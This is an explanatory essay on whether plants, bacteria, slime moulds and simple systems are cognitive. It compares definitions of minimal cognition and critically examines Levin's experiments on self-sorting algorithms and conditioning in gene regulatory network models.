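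The experiment supports the word "decision" better than the word "cognition", because risk sensitivity theory describes what a well-adapted organism should do, not whether it has a mind. The experiment also comes closer to Figdor's standard than most plant examples do, because it applies a mathematical theory developed for animals to a plant and could have failed.

The philosopher David Colaço argues that studying plant cognition is valuable even if plants are not cognitive, partly because researchers are still working out what cognition is rather than checking plants against an agreed list. In the dispute over the pea maze, for example, both sides had to ask whether light was working as a reward, which is a useful question about conditioning whatever peas can do. Colaço's argument justifies doing the experiments, but researchers who rely on it have no reason to announce beforehand that plants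 are intelligent.

### The dispute in 2026

In a September 2026 review, Rosciglione takes a position between the two camps. She rejects plant intelligence in the strong sense of conscious, representational or deliberative problem-solving, but accepts a minimal, non-conscious kind of cognition in plants. She also grades what researchers have called plant memory, and rates some of the best-known examples poorly.

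In vernalisation, a long cold spell enables certain plants to flower that would not flower without it. In priming, a plant that has survived an attack keeps its defences ready and responds faster to the next one. Both effects last, but Rosciglione argues that persistence is not enough for learning or cognitive memory. There must also be evidence that the plant uses what it retained flexibly and according to context, and that the change meets independent criteria for learning. She notes that researchers have recently urged caution about consciousness and fully animal-like associative learning in plants.

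This is much more careful than calling every lasting change a memory, and it answers part of the trivialisation charge, because some plant responses now fail the test. But Rosciglione also describes cognition more loosely, as the processes by which an organism integrates relevant information and adjusts its later responses to its state, its past and its surroundings. Priming seems to fit that description well, so excluding it depends on her stricter criteria. One of these requires that a simple stimulus–response description be inadequate, and whether a behaviour meets it depends on how hard someone has tried to find such a description. The S-shaped curve shows that behaviour that looks like a choice can have a fairly simple description.

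In the same month, on 8 September, The Guardian covered the wider argument in a report by Samanth Subramanian on slime moulds and the "bitter debate over the nature of intelligence", as Improbable Research's *Slime Molds and a double Prize winner* (2026) records. The report follows Toshiyuki Nakagaki, who ran the maze experiment, and Michael Levin, who helped to launch the programme of basal cognition. Nakagaki's two Ig Nobel Prizes, which are awarded for funny and thought-provoking research, show how loosely the findings are labelled. He and his colleagues won the cognitive science prize in 2008 for the maze experiment and the transportation planning prize in 2010 for the Tokyo railway experiment, although the same adaptation of tubes to flow can explain both results.

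The Oxford zoologist Alex Kacelnik argues that terms like "cognition" have specific meanings, and that applying them indiscriminately to organisms without brains could make them less precise, according to Exame's *Fungos mucilaginosos 'sem cérebro' desafiam o que se sabe sobre inteligência* (2026), which summarises the Guardian report.

Kacelnik was one of Dener's co-authors on the pea experiment, so his objection can't be put down to a lack of interest in plants or a belief that ideas from animal behaviour have no place in botany. He helped derive a prediction about roots from a theory of animal foraging and test it, without having to call the pea cognitive. His example is harder for defenders to answer than the 2007 letter, since it suggests that they could keep their experiments and give up the disputed word. Their best reply is that his objection seems to assume "cognition" has a single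 specific meaning, when even people who study only animals use it in different ways.

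## Definitions of minimal cognition, tried on five systems

Alex Kacelnik complains that "cognition" is losing its specific meaning, but this is hard to judge because researchers disagree about what that meaning is. This section compares several quite different definitions by applying each to the same five systems: a thermostat, the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, a pea plant, the slime mould *Physarum* and a honeybee. Almost nobody thinks a thermostat is cognitive, so a definition that includes it is probably too broad. The honeybee is the strongest candidate of the five, although Waddell and Park (2025), in *Cognitive primitives of the insect brain*, say that some people still deny cognition to "lower" organisms.

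### How a bacterium finds food

*E. coli* is a useful test case because biologists know in detail how it finds food. It swims by rotating its flagella, usually about six of them. When they turn anticlockwise, they push the cell forward in a "run" of up to a few seconds. Turning clockwise makes the cell tumble for about a tenth of a second, which changes its direction by 60° on average. The cell finds food by changing how often it tumbles, since it can't steer.

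The cell is too small to gain much by comparing the concentration of food at its two ends, so it compares the present with the recent past. This behaviour is called *chemotaxis*, and van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken (2006), in *Principles of Minimal Cognition*, describe how it works:

1. Food molecules bind to some of the cell's roughly 8,000 receptors.
2. The occupied receptors make an enzyme called CheA less active.
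3. CheA normally adds phosphate to another protein, CheY, which then binds to the flagella and makes a tumble more likely. With CheA less active, there is less of this tumble signal and the cell runs for longer. These steps take milliseconds.
4. Over seconds to minutes, other enzymes attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, until CheA is as active as it was before the food arrived.

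The tags therefore record how much food there was a few seconds ago, and the cell responds to the difference between that record and the present concentration. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the recorded concentration *m* moves halfway towards the real concentration *c* every second, and the cell tumbles 1 − (*c* − *m*)/4 times a second. Where food is evenly spread, *c* equals *m* and the cell tumbles once a second. If the concentration jumps by one unit and stays there, the rate falls to 0.75, recovers to 0.88 after one second and 0.94 after two, and soon returns to 1, even though there is more food than before.

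If the cell is swimming towards food and the concentration rises by one unit every second, the difference approaches 2 and the rate falls to 0.5. If it is swimming away, the rate rises to 1.5. Runs towards the food therefore last longer than runs away from it, so the cell drifts towards the food even though its tumbles are random.

In a habituation experiment, step 4 would count as sensory adaptation, which researchers try to rule out. Here the dulled sense is useful because it lets the cell detect change. Engineers call this arrangement integral feedback and also use it in machines, so the control mechanism alone cannot distinguish a bacterium from a thermostat.

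### Cognition as a means of staying alive

Pamela Lyon's proposal is the broadest. In *The biogenic approach to cognition*, she contrasts the anthropogenic approach, which takes human cognition as the model and works down to simpler cases, with her biogenic approach, which starts from what living things need to stay alive and works up. She argues that biology should constrain any account of cognition because cognition evolved in organisms that had to maintain themselves.

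*Counting with Cilia* quotes the basal cognition programme's current description of cognition as a toolkit of capacities for becoming familiar with features of the environment, valuing them, and exploring, exploiting or evading them in pursuit of "existential goals" such as survival. In *The cognitive cell*, Lyon (2015) looks in bacteria for capacities including memory, learning, communication and *valence* (things counting as good or bad for the organism). Reid also lists sensing, navigation and decision-making. Since Lyon and Cheng accept that all life qualifies, the toolkit is more useful for comparing organisms than for deciding which are cognitive.

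Some writers go further and equate cognition with life. Dodig-Crnkovic (2022), in *Cognition as Morphological/Morphogenetic Embodied Computation In Vivo*, cites John Stewart's formula "cognition = life". Van Duijn and colleagues object that this makes the word "cognition" redundant, because explaining cognition then becomes explaining life. They say a useful definition should help distinguish a rabbit's cognitive processes from a carrot's.

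By their own definition, a minimally cognitive organism has a mechanism that coordinates sensing with movement, and this mechanism belongs to a body that continually produces and maintains itself, a process that Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named *autopoiesis*. Chemotaxis in *E. coli* qualifies because it moves the cell, which changes what the cell's metabolism has to work with. The bacterium's response to lactose does not qualify. When glucose runs low and lactose is plentiful, *E. coli* switches on the *lac* operon, a group of genes that allows it to digest lactose. This adapts the cell to its surroundings, but only by changing its metabolism.

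The distinction is clear, but it doesn't explain why moving towards food should be cognitive when switching to a new food is not. Van Duijn and colleagues argue that evolution could elaborate sensorimotor coordination into the behaviour of larger animals, including people. That is a good reason to study chemotaxis as a possible starting point for cognition, but it doesn't show that chemotaxis is itself cognitive, because a cognitive process can evolve from one that is not.

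The requirement of a self-maintaining body also affects which systems count as cognitive. Dodig-Crnkovic describes experiments by Hanczyc and Ikegami on an oil droplet that starts to move through water when a chemical reaction inside it makes it asymmetrical. They concluded that simple chemical systems can have sensorimotor coupling. The droplet would therefore meet the first half of the definition and would be excluded only because it does not produce and maintain itself.

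### When the nervous system has its own needs

In *On What Makes Certain Dynamical Systems Cognitive* (2006), Barandiaran and Moreno propose a stricter condition. They argue that behaviour cannot show whether a system is cognitive, because a system that isn't cognitive could behave the same way, so a definition has to concern the system's internal organisation.

In an animal, metabolism builds and feeds the nervous system but does not determine its moment-to-moment activity. Barandiaran and Moreno call this *decoupling*. A neuron's activity is easier to predict from other neurons, and from what the animal is sensing and doing, than from the state of the animal's kidneys. Any decoupled system would meet their definition, even one without neurons, as long as it is part of a body that maintains itself.

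Decoupling is necessary for cognition but not enough. At first, a young animal keeps a pattern of neural activity because the resulting behaviour is good for its body. As more patterns form, they come to depend on each other, until disturbing one can destabilise many. In Barandiaran and Moreno's view, cognition appears when preserving these patterns and their dependence on each other becomes the main regulator of the nervous system.

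Barandiaran and Moreno's example is a dog called Coggy, who is friendly even to strangers but barks at his owner, Phil, when Phil comes home with an unfamiliar smell. They think metabolism, evolution and learning don't easily explain the barking, and suggest that Coggy is reacting because his usual way of identifying Phil has failed. But wariness of a mismatch could easily be an evolved protection against danger. Barandiaran and Moreno admit that clear natural examples are hard to find, because an animal's behaviour also has to keep it alive. They also say that nobody has studied the organisation of a whole brain in the way their definition needs, which makes the definition hard to apply even to a bee.

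Miłkowski (2017), in *Is Empiricism Empirically False?*, adopts Barandiaran and Moreno's definition over van Duijn's because he thinks cognition can exist without senses. He cites a computer model of a tube-shaped animal whose excitable cells coordinate their activity across the whole body with no sensory input, and says the model meets their criteria. His reading of the criteria seems too generous. Heart muscle also coordinates its contractions without sensing the outside world, and nobody calls a heart cognitive. Barandiaran and Moreno themselves expect that the most primitive nervous systems ran mainly on innate constraints, before any self-preserving web existed.

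### Representations and clusters

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa start from psychology instead. They hold that cognition requires representations whose meaning does not depend on an interpreter. The word "exit" above a door has its meaning only because people read it that way, while a person's belief about where the exit is has its meaning without anyone interpreting it. They were arguing against the idea that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind, and their condition excludes the notebook.

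Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims mention that Adams has also required *intensionality* (spelt with an "s"). A state is intensional if it can pick something out under one description but not another. A man can want the drink on the left without wanting the poisoned drink, even if they are the same drink.

Carrying information is not enough for representation in this sense. Schlicht (2018), in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age. He argues that an organism can pursue an existing object without representations but needs them to be directed at something that does not exist. The honeybees that searched near a particular landmark for a feeder the experimenters had removed are a reasonable candidate for having such representations.

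*E. coli* is harder to assess. Miłkowski says that many theorists deny representations to animals that can only move or grow in response to a stimulus. But if an experimenter suddenly adds food evenly throughout the dish, the bacterium will run for longer, as if swimming towards food, although no direction is better than any other. This looks like a mistake, and the chemical tags behind it do not depend on anyone interpreting them. It is a mistake if the cell's state stands for "food ahead", but not if it stands for "more food than before". Nothing in the cell's behaviour seems to favour either reading.

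Some philosophers would settle this by asking what natural selection favoured the mechanism for, but Barandiaran and Moreno reject that approach. They argue that selecting cars by colour would not give a car the purpose of pleasing its owner. The comparison is a little unfair, because a car's colour does not help it work, while the tags control how the bacterium swims. Still, it shows why selection alone does not prove that a state means something to the system that contains it.

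In 2015 Cameron Buckner proposed that cognition is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together, though a cognitive system need not have all of them. They include sensitivity to context, responding at a suitable speed, forming categories, learning abstract concepts and combining information from several senses. According to Miłkowski, the cluster reflects how comparative psychologists use the word "cognition", and the earliest nervous systems would not qualify as cognitive under this definition. An advantage of the proposal is that researchers can check whether the properties occur together in animals, and could revise or abandon it if they don't.

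### Four criteria from fungi

The newest proposal comes from research on fungi. Šekrst (2026), in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, sets out four criteria:

- The system uses feedback to regulate its behaviour.
- It keeps its internal conditions within the limits it needs to continue existing.
- Its past interactions with the environment change its structure or behaviour.
- It can change over different time scales in ways that prepare it for the future.

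Šekrst rejects the requirement that cognition involve representations because it cannot account for organisms that use their past without symbols or neurons. In one experiment she describes, a wood-decaying fungus grew from one block of wood to another. The researchers then moved the original block to fresh soil, and more of the new growth came from the side that had faced the second block. She calls this memory, but acknowledges that more living fragments may simply have remained on that side and that she knows of no independent replication.

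In another experiment, researchers exposed 19 species of soil fungi to mild heat and later to stronger heat. In eight of them, the mild heat improved growth during the stronger heat. Šekrst counts this "priming" as memory because the fungus uses its past exposure to protect itself. Rosciglione, writing about plants, does not accept priming as enough for cognitive memory. The disagreement matters because many organisms can prime their defences.

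Šekrst's main evidence that fungi prepare for the future is that they supply their spores with molecules that reflect the conditions in which the spores formed. This helps some offspring if they meet similar conditions, but it is weak evidence that an individual fungus anticipates anything, because natural selection could have produced this, just as it produces seeds that contain food.

### The verdicts

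The table applies the six proposals to the five systems. "Stated" means that whoever made the proposal gave the verdict or said something that directly settles it. The other verdicts are inferred from the definitions.

| Proposal | Thermostat | *E. coli* | Pea plant | *Physarum* | Honeybee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon's biogenic toolkit | No (inferred) | Yes (stated) | Yes (stated) | Yes (stated) | Yes (stated) |
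| Sensorimotor coordination in a self-maintaining body | No (inferred) | Yes (stated) | Unclear (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Decoupled activity that preserves itself | No (stated) | No (stated) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Probably (inferred) |
| Representations with unborrowed meaning | No (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) | Probably (inferred) |
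| Buckner's cluster | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) | Probably (inferred) |
| Šekrst's four criteria | No (inferred) | Probably (inferred) | Probably (inferred) | Probably (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |

The sharpest disagreement is about *E. coli*. In 1997 Moreno and two colleagues wrote that a bacterium's flagellar movements could equally be described as changes in its metabolism, and they tied cognition to nervous systems. Van Duijn and colleagues reply that the chemotaxis system depends on metabolism for energy but is organised separately from it, much as a nervous system is. Their case is good because the receptors respond to chemicals outside the cell and the result is a movement. But this shows only that the bacterium's control system is decoupled from its metabolism. Barandiaran and Moreno also require activity that preserves its own organisation,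 and chemotaxis seems to serve only the cell's needs.

The pea plant is a difficult case because it moves mostly by growing. *Senomic view of the cell*, which argues that all cells are cognitive, says that plant organs sense gravity and light in one place and bend in another. That resembles sensorimotor coordination. But van Duijn and colleagues distinguish changing position from changing metabolism, and a pea does both at once because it changes position by building new tissue. Barandiaran and Moreno note that fast movement in multicellular organisms depends on specialised organs that work independently of growth and self-maintenance, and contrast this with how plants mainly interact with their environment.

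*Physarum* clearly coordinates sensing with movement, because food and repellents alter the internal flow that moves it. But this flow also carries nutrients around the cell, so the slime mould's behaviour is much less separate from its metabolism than a bee's, and arguably less separate than that of *E. coli*. It could therefore pass van Duijn's test of sensorimotor coordination and fail Barandiaran and Moreno's test of separation from metabolism.

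Even the honeybee is rated only "probably" in three rows. Experiments suggest that bees learn rules about number and size, which fits Buckner's cluster, but nobody has shown that their neural activity mainly preserves its own organisation. Bees may use representations when they search for a missing feeder, though sceptics could look for a simpler explanation.

### Does a thermostat count?

The standard objection to broad definitions, such as those that count any sensing and adjusting as cognition, is that a thermostat meets them. It senses the temperature and acts to keep it within a certain range.

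Some definitions are open to this objection. Ulric Neisser's 1967 textbook definition covers all the processes by which sensory input is "transformed, reduced, elaborated, stored, recovered and used". A digital thermostat converts a temperature into a number, stores it, compares it with a setting and uses the result, so it meets much of this description, although Neisser was writing about human psychology. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* quotes a definition by Bourgine and Stewart, in which a system is cognitive if sensory inputs trigger actions that "satisfy a viability constraint". As quoted, this does not specify whose viability matters, so a greenhouse thermostat could meet it by keeping orchids alive.

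The biological definitions in the table avoid the problem by requiring the system to act on its own behalf. Barandiaran and Moreno explain this requirement most clearly. A thermostat set to 23°C doesn't depend on that temperature, because somebody else chose it and the device would work just as well at 15°C. A living cell must keep its internal chemistry within certain limits or it will fall apart. They borrow the philosopher Hans Jonas's point that a machine oscillating out of control is failing only by its builders' standards.

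A thermostat that learns when a household gets up, and warms the kitchen beforehand, meets three of Šekrst's four criteria because it uses feedback, changes with experience and prepares for the future. If it also monitors its own battery and dims its display to save power, it seems to regulate one of the conditions for its continued operation, as the fourth requires. Šekrst could answer that by "active" regulation she means self-organised regulation "intrinsic to living systems". That reading excludes the device, but only because it requires the system to be alive.

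She also calls her framework substrate-neutral and draws on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who held that adaptive systems need not be living. It is therefore unclear whether her criteria require life. In reply to a related worry, she says that a bent branch does not remember the force that bent it, because the bend plays no part in keeping the tree alive. This does not settle the question. The learning thermostat's stored schedule helps control its behaviour, so the thermostat could fail this test only because it has no life to maintain.

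Of the other proposals, Lyon's and van Duijn's require life. Barandiaran and Moreno require a system that builds and maintains itself, which life very unlike that on Earth might also do. Their definition therefore excludes any robot that does not build itself, even though they object that equating cognition with self-construction would be awkward for robotics for the same reason. Adams and Aizawa's condition and Buckner's cluster do not mention life, so an artificial system could in principle meet them.

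Requiring that a cognitive system be alive has the advantage of giving a standard of success that does not depend on an observer. But a carrot needs to stay alive as much as a rabbit does, so this need cannot be what makes the rabbit more cognitive. Defenders of the requirement have to show that life is necessary for cognition, and the arguments from Jonas and from Barandiaran and Moreno are mainly about purpose. Someone could accept that a thermostat has no purposes of its own and still doubt that every cognitive process needs them. Schlicht thinks a theory of cognition should leave room for artificial intelligence, and he regards it as a problem when a theory counts all living things, and nothing else, as cognitive.

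### Do narrow definitions only describe animals?

Critics of the narrower definitions say that they only describe cognition as it occurs in humans or animals. Lyon and Keijzer, in *The Human Stain*, compare the problem to staining a sample for a microscope. A stain makes some structures stand out, and a researcher who always uses the same one may come to think that only those structures matter. If psychologists build a definition from abstract concepts and reasoning, learning that bacteria fail it tells us little about bacteria.

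This criticism has some force against Buckner's cluster, since comparative psychologists developed the concept while studying animals. Waddell and Park likewise argue that researchers framed language, reasoning and planning in ways that set humans apart, so we should not be surprised when insects seem to lack them. They recommend breaking these abilities into basic operations that people and insects may share.

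However, the origin of a definition does not make it wrong. Chemists first learned about acids from a few sour liquids and later found a property that explained what those liquids had in common. A defender of the cluster could say that its properties occur together for a reason, perhaps because a flexible learning mechanism produces several of them. If so, there is a real and important difference between organisms inside the cluster and those outside it. The reply fails if the properties vary independently, with one species learning categories but not combining its senses, and another doing the reverse.

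Adams and Aizawa have a somewhat different defence, because their condition does not mention brains or animals. The condition is hard to apply because there is no agreed way to tell whether a state has a meaning of its own, as the bacterium's chemical tags show. When researchers are unsure, they may judge by how closely the organism resembles an animal.

### A threshold or a continuum

If cognition comes in degrees, arguing about which organisms have it may seem pointless. According to *The brain is not mental!*, the biogenic approach assumes that information processing in simple organisms lies on a continuum with human cognition. *Bioelectric networks* argues that every person began as a single egg cell and acquired a mind gradually, so cognition did not appear suddenly. Michael Levin's approach is therefore to measure how much a system can do, instead of first deciding whether it is cognitive.

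The argument from development is good evidence against a sharp boundary, but it does not show that the egg was already slightly cognitive, because a quality can start from nothing and increase by degrees. People become adults gradually, for example, and it doesn't follow that a newborn is slightly adult.

Several authors therefore treat cognition as a continuum with a threshold. Šekrst says that cognition varies continuously in complexity and that her criteria mark its minimum, although she denies that they are strictly sufficient for cognition in general. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a "vast cognitive spectrum" that begins with sensorimotor coordination. Barandiaran and Moreno doubt that there are rigid boundaries, but still want to know what makes one system more cognitive than another. Anyone who places a bacterium and a bee on the same scale has to say what it measures, which brings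 back the disagreements about movement, representation and self-maintenance.

### Doing without a definition

Colin Allen argued in 2017 against trying to define cognition at all, pointing out that biology has managed without an agreed definition of life. On this view, most of the table records how different researchers use a word, and the useful work is finding out what each organism can do and how.

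Miłkowski similarly thinks that researchers can use different concepts of cognition for different purposes, provided that they don't duplicate each other's work or confuse each other across disciplines. The proviso matters because a microbiologist who calls chemotaxis cognitive may mean that the bacterium senses, remembers and moves, while a psychologist may take the claim to imply concepts or reasoning.

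Without a shared definition of cognition, "Are peas cognitive?" is a poor question for an experiment. It is much better to test whether a pea can associate a fan with light, since researchers could settle that without agreeing on what "cognitive" means. But Allen's advice helps less when a system meets many of the behavioural conditions and few of the biological ones. A researcher who declines to define cognition can still describe what the learning thermostat does, but has no grounds for saying that it would be a mistake to call it cognitive.

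## Behavioural tests applied to sorting algorithms and gene networks

Michael Levin, like Colin Allen, does not expect a definition to settle which systems are cognitive, but he still wants to say how much cognition each one has. Levin (2022) argues in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* that this is an empirical question, and that the right amount of cognition to attribute to a system is the amount that lets experimenters predict and control it most efficiently.

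Levin's main example is a pigeon that has to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. An engineer could in theory produce this behaviour by connecting equipment to individual neurons, but a trainer who knows nothing about neurons can do it with rewards. Training works because the pigeon does most of the computation itself, so Levin classes it as a learning agent. He doesn't describe a thermos this way, because thermodynamics explains its behaviour at least as well as any account of what it "knows", but he treats a thermostat as a primitive version of a system with goals.

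In the IAI TV interview *Michael Levin*, Levin compares molecular medicine to programming a computer in the 1940s, when people moved the cables by hand. He thinks biologists rewire cells because they assume that only brains can learn. If he is right, behavioural tests are worth trying on systems that nobody suspects of cognition. His group has tried them on computer programs and simulated genes.

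### Numbers that sort themselves

A sorting algorithm is a procedure for putting a list in order. Normally one central program moves the numbers around. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, instead gave each number its own rule for moving, as a rough model of cells arranging themselves in an embryo. They adapted three textbook algorithms:

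- **Bubble:** a number swaps with either neighbour if the two are in the wrong order.
- **Insertion:** a number swaps with a larger left-hand neighbour, but only once everything to its left is in order.
- **Selection:** a number aims for the leftmost place and swaps with the occupant if the occupant is larger. Otherwise it aims one place further right.

The table shows five numbers following the Bubble rule. For simplicity they move one pair at a time, whereas in the study all the numbers acted in parallel. The score is what Zhang and colleagues call "sortedness", the percentage of numbers that are larger than the number to their left (the first number always counts). The last column counts all the pairs that are in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours.

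| Swap | List | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 2 5 1 3 | 60% | 6 |
| 4 and 2 | 2 4 5 1 3 | 80% | 5 |
| 5 and 1 | 2 4 1 5 3 | 60% | 4 |
| 4 and 1 | 2 1 4 5 3 | 60% | 3 |
| 2 and 1 | 1 2 4 5 3 | 80% | 2 |
| 5 and 3 | 1 2 4 3 5 | 80% | 1 |
| 4 and 3 | 1 2 3 4 5 | 100% | 0 |

### Stuck numbers

Zhang and colleagues then "froze" up to three numbers in a list of 100. Some frozen numbers could not start a swap but could still be moved by others, and some could not move at all. The researchers counted an error wherever a number in the final list was smaller than the one before it. The self-moving numbers produced fewer errors than the traditional programs, but those programs are an easy baseline to beat because they are written as if every move succeeds.

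The rules explain much of this tolerance. Under the Bubble rule, either number in a misplaced pair can start the swap, so one number that never starts a swap makes no difference. The average error in that condition was indeed zero. (With three such numbers it was 2.64, which is puzzling, because only two frozen neighbours can stay in the wrong order and three frozen numbers make at most two such pairs. The simulation may have differed from the published rule, or stopped early.)

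Numbers following the Bubble rule cannot get past a number that cannot move at all. If the 5 in the example cannot move, the list ends as 2 4 5 1 3. No number is in its correct place, yet the list contains only one error and its sortedness is 80%. In a long list, each immovable number should cause about two errors, one on either side. Zhang and colleagues report averages of 1.91, 3.72 and 5.37 errors for one, two and three immovable numbers. Under the Selection rule, numbers can swap at a distance, so the other numbers can still be sorted around an immovable one, leaving about one error for each. The reported averages are 1.0, 1.96 and 2.91.

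### Moving away from order

The second reported effect is "delayed gratification", the ability to move away from a goal temporarily to reach it later. William James thought this distinguished intelligence from simple attraction, since a magnet pulled towards another magnet will not go round a piece of wood between them. Zhang and colleagues measured it by taking the rise in sortedness after a fall, subtracting the fall, and dividing the result by the fall.

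A random process would also move backwards sometimes, so they checked whether backtracking increased with the number of obstacles. For the Bubble rule, the average score rose from 0.24 with no frozen numbers to 0.37 with three. For Insertion it rose from 1.10 to 1.19, and Selection showed no clear trend. They concluded that Bubble and Insertion backtrack in a way that depends on context.

The table above suggests a less interesting explanation, which is that the apparent backtracking comes from how sortedness is measured. Sortedness falls from 80% to 60% at the second swap, although nothing is in the way. But the number of misplaced pairs falls by one at every swap. This is always true under the Bubble and Insertion rules, even with frozen numbers, because swapping two neighbours does not affect the order of any other pair. The number of misplaced pairs is also the number of neighbour-to-neighbour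 swaps still needed, so it is a better measure of distance from the goal. By that measure, the two rules credited with context-sensitive backtracking never backtrack.

Obstacles change how sortedness fluctuates, and the small increase in the scores still needs an explanation, but the increase is not evidence that the list takes a detour. Selection comes closer to a real detour. In an example from the paper, the number 3 cannot move into the third place because a frozen number is there, so it goes to the fourth, and sortedness falls until other numbers have moved. But the Selection rule already makes the next place a number's target when the number cannot move into its current target, and backtracking did not clearly increase with obstacles under this rule.

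### Clustering by rule

The third and most surprising effect appeared when Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned different rules to the numbers in one list. The mixed lists still sorted themselves, but numbers following the same rule tended to gather next to each other during sorting, although no rule refers to a neighbour's rule. With two rules, the clustering score, which is the share of numbers whose left-hand neighbour follows the same rule, starts at about 0.5, rises during sorting, and returns to 0.5 once the list is sorted.

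However, 0.5 is too low a baseline for the peak score. As a control, the researchers gave every number the same rule but labelled the numbers as if they followed two different rules. The peak score in these lists was also above 0.5, probably because any fluctuating score peaks above its average.

| Mixture | Peak with identical rules | Peak with different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and Selection | 0.65 | 0.72 |
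| Bubble and Insertion | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Selection and Insertion | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The effect is therefore real but modest. It is largest in the two mixtures that include Selection, which suggests that speed is responsible. A list of Selection numbers took about 1,100 swaps to sort, while a list using either of the other two rules took more than 2,400. If runners and walkers set off together in random order, the runners will soon be next to each other at the front, even if they have no preference for being together.

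Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation with lists containing ten copies of each value from 1 to 10. Equal numbers can stay in any order, so clusters could now survive to the end. They did in the two mixtures with Selection, and the researchers accept that differences in efficiency can explain this. They nevertheless write in their discussion that the numbers act as though they have "a strong affinity for each other". Slowing the Selection numbers to the speed of the others would be a good test, because the clusters should then persist only if there is such an affinity.

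### Conditioning a simulated gene network

In a *gene regulatory network*, genes make products that turn other genes up or down. Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022), in *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, tested 35 published models of such networks and of related protein pathways. Each model uses equations to describe how the level of every substance changes over time, so an experimenter can raise or lower one substance and observe the others.

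In each test, three substances played the roles of the food, the metronome and the saliva in Pavlov's experiment. A pretest checked that the food changed the response and the metronome did not. The researchers then stimulated the food and the metronome together, usually at 100 times the normal level, and tested whether the metronome alone now changed the response. They repeated this for every possible assignment of roles.

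Of the 35 models, 31 showed at least one of five kinds of memory, so at most 31 passed the conditioning test. In the simplest kind, which 30 models showed, a strong stimulus changes the response and the change persists after the stimulus ends. In another, called transfer memory, presenting the food alone is enough to make the metronome trigger the response. In an animal experiment, that result would count against conditioning, because pairing the food with the metronome made no difference.

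The share of models that passed is also a lenient measure, because a model counted if any assignment of the three roles to its substances worked. A typical model had ten substances, which allows 720 assignments (10 × 9 × 8). If each assignment had an independent 1% chance of success, more than 99.9% of such models would pass. Real assignments are not independent, and the pretest excludes many of them, but the calculation shows why a baseline is necessary.

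Biswas and colleagues compared the biological models with 500 random networks of similar size and connections. Most kinds of memory were more common in the biological models, so the tests detect something that networks have to different degrees. When the researchers trained a second association after the first, every network, biological or random, lost both, whereas a dog that has learned what a metronome means does not forget it when it learns about a bell.

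Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin later analysed 29 biological networks before, during and after conditioning (*Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, 2025; corrected February 2026). They found that training increased *causal emergence*, a measure of how far a system is more than the sum of its parts, and argue that learning can "reify the existence of an agent".

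Emergence in this sense is weak evidence that a system is an agent. *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* sets out one definition, on which a feature of a whole system is emergent if it predicts the system's future better than any subset of the parts does. Imagine a box that holds two coins and, every minute, randomly turns over both or neither. Seeing one coin doesn't help predict what comes next, but if the coins match now, they will always match. The match is emergent, but nobody would call the coins an agent. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) uses a different measure and also finds emergent levels in many simple systems.

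### Too general or too weak?

A small switch is enough to pass the basic conditioning test. Suppose that food and a metronome together start production of a protein, which then promotes its own production and so never runs out. The response occurs if there is food, or if the metronome and the protein are both present. The metronome alone has no effect before training, but after a single pairing with food it always triggers the response.

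Biologists already explain much cellular memory in this way. *Improvement of the memory function of a mutual repression network* describes it as a circuit staying in a new stable state after the signal that moved it there has gone. Biswas and colleagues also compare their simplest memory to an electronic latch, and suggest that feedback loops may explain some of the others. Researchers have applied Pavlov's procedure to electronic components too. In *Mimicking Pavlovian Conditioning with WSe2 Phototransistors*, a voltage stood for the food and light for the bell, and the researchers counted any current above 150 nanoamperes as salivation.

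So the basic test detects whether a past coincidence has changed how a system responds. That is worth knowing about a gene network, but it is weak evidence of cognition because a very simple mechanism can produce it. The switch would fail stricter tests such as Rescorla's random control, because one accidental overlap of food and metronome would set it permanently. It would also fail a test of *extinction*, in which an animal gradually stops responding to a metronome that no longer precedes food.

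Another test is *blocking*. A dog that already expects food after a metronome learns little about a light presented with the metronome, because the light adds no information about the food. Software can pass all of these tests. *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases* describes a neural network model that shows extinction, blocking and sensitivity to contingency. The stricter tests are better because they distinguish learning to predict from simply switching between states, and it does not matter that some machines pass them.

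### Is usefulness the right standard?

Critics of Levin's approach object, as critics of plant intelligence do, that a permissive definition trivialises cognition. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), including Levin, report this objection in *Cognition spaces* and reply that it is a matter for experiment. They argue that researchers should apply the tools of behavioural science to new systems and find out where those tools offer practical advantages.

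The reply has some merit because it allows an attribution to fail, as with the thermos. But the attribution also seems to fail for the sorting numbers. Their rules are enough to predict how many errors a wall will cause, and "delayed gratification" and "affinity" add no further predictions. Zhang and colleagues answer that new concepts are necessary because people can explain such behaviour afterwards but rarely foresee it. Thinking of the numbers as cells with habits did lead them to look for clustering, which computer scientists apparently had not done. The idea is therefore useful for prompting research, but that does not make it the best account of what the numbers do.

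The usefulness of a description also depends on who uses it. The owner of an old car may predict its behaviour quite well by saying that it hates damp mornings, but a mechanic does better by thinking about the ignition. Levin accepts that the degree of agency depends on the observer. But he also says that it may someday be possible to control a pigeon one neuron at a time. If that became easier than training, his standard would imply that pigeons had become less cognitive, even though they hadn't changed. Experiments cannot answer this objection, because they can show which tools work on a system but not that this is what makes it cognitive.

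His claim about gene networks is easier to test. Biswas and colleagues suggest pairing a drug that has dangerous side effects with a harmless one until the harmless one produces the benefit alone. A 2022 patent application by Levin and Biswas covers treatment with a drug and an inert agent, and Levin receives research funding from a company that hopes to use the basal cognition of molecular networks in medicine. In the group's simulations of related treatments, 27 of the 35 models habituated to a repeated stimulus, a possible model of drug resistance, and in 17 of those the researchers found another stimulus that could break the habituation.

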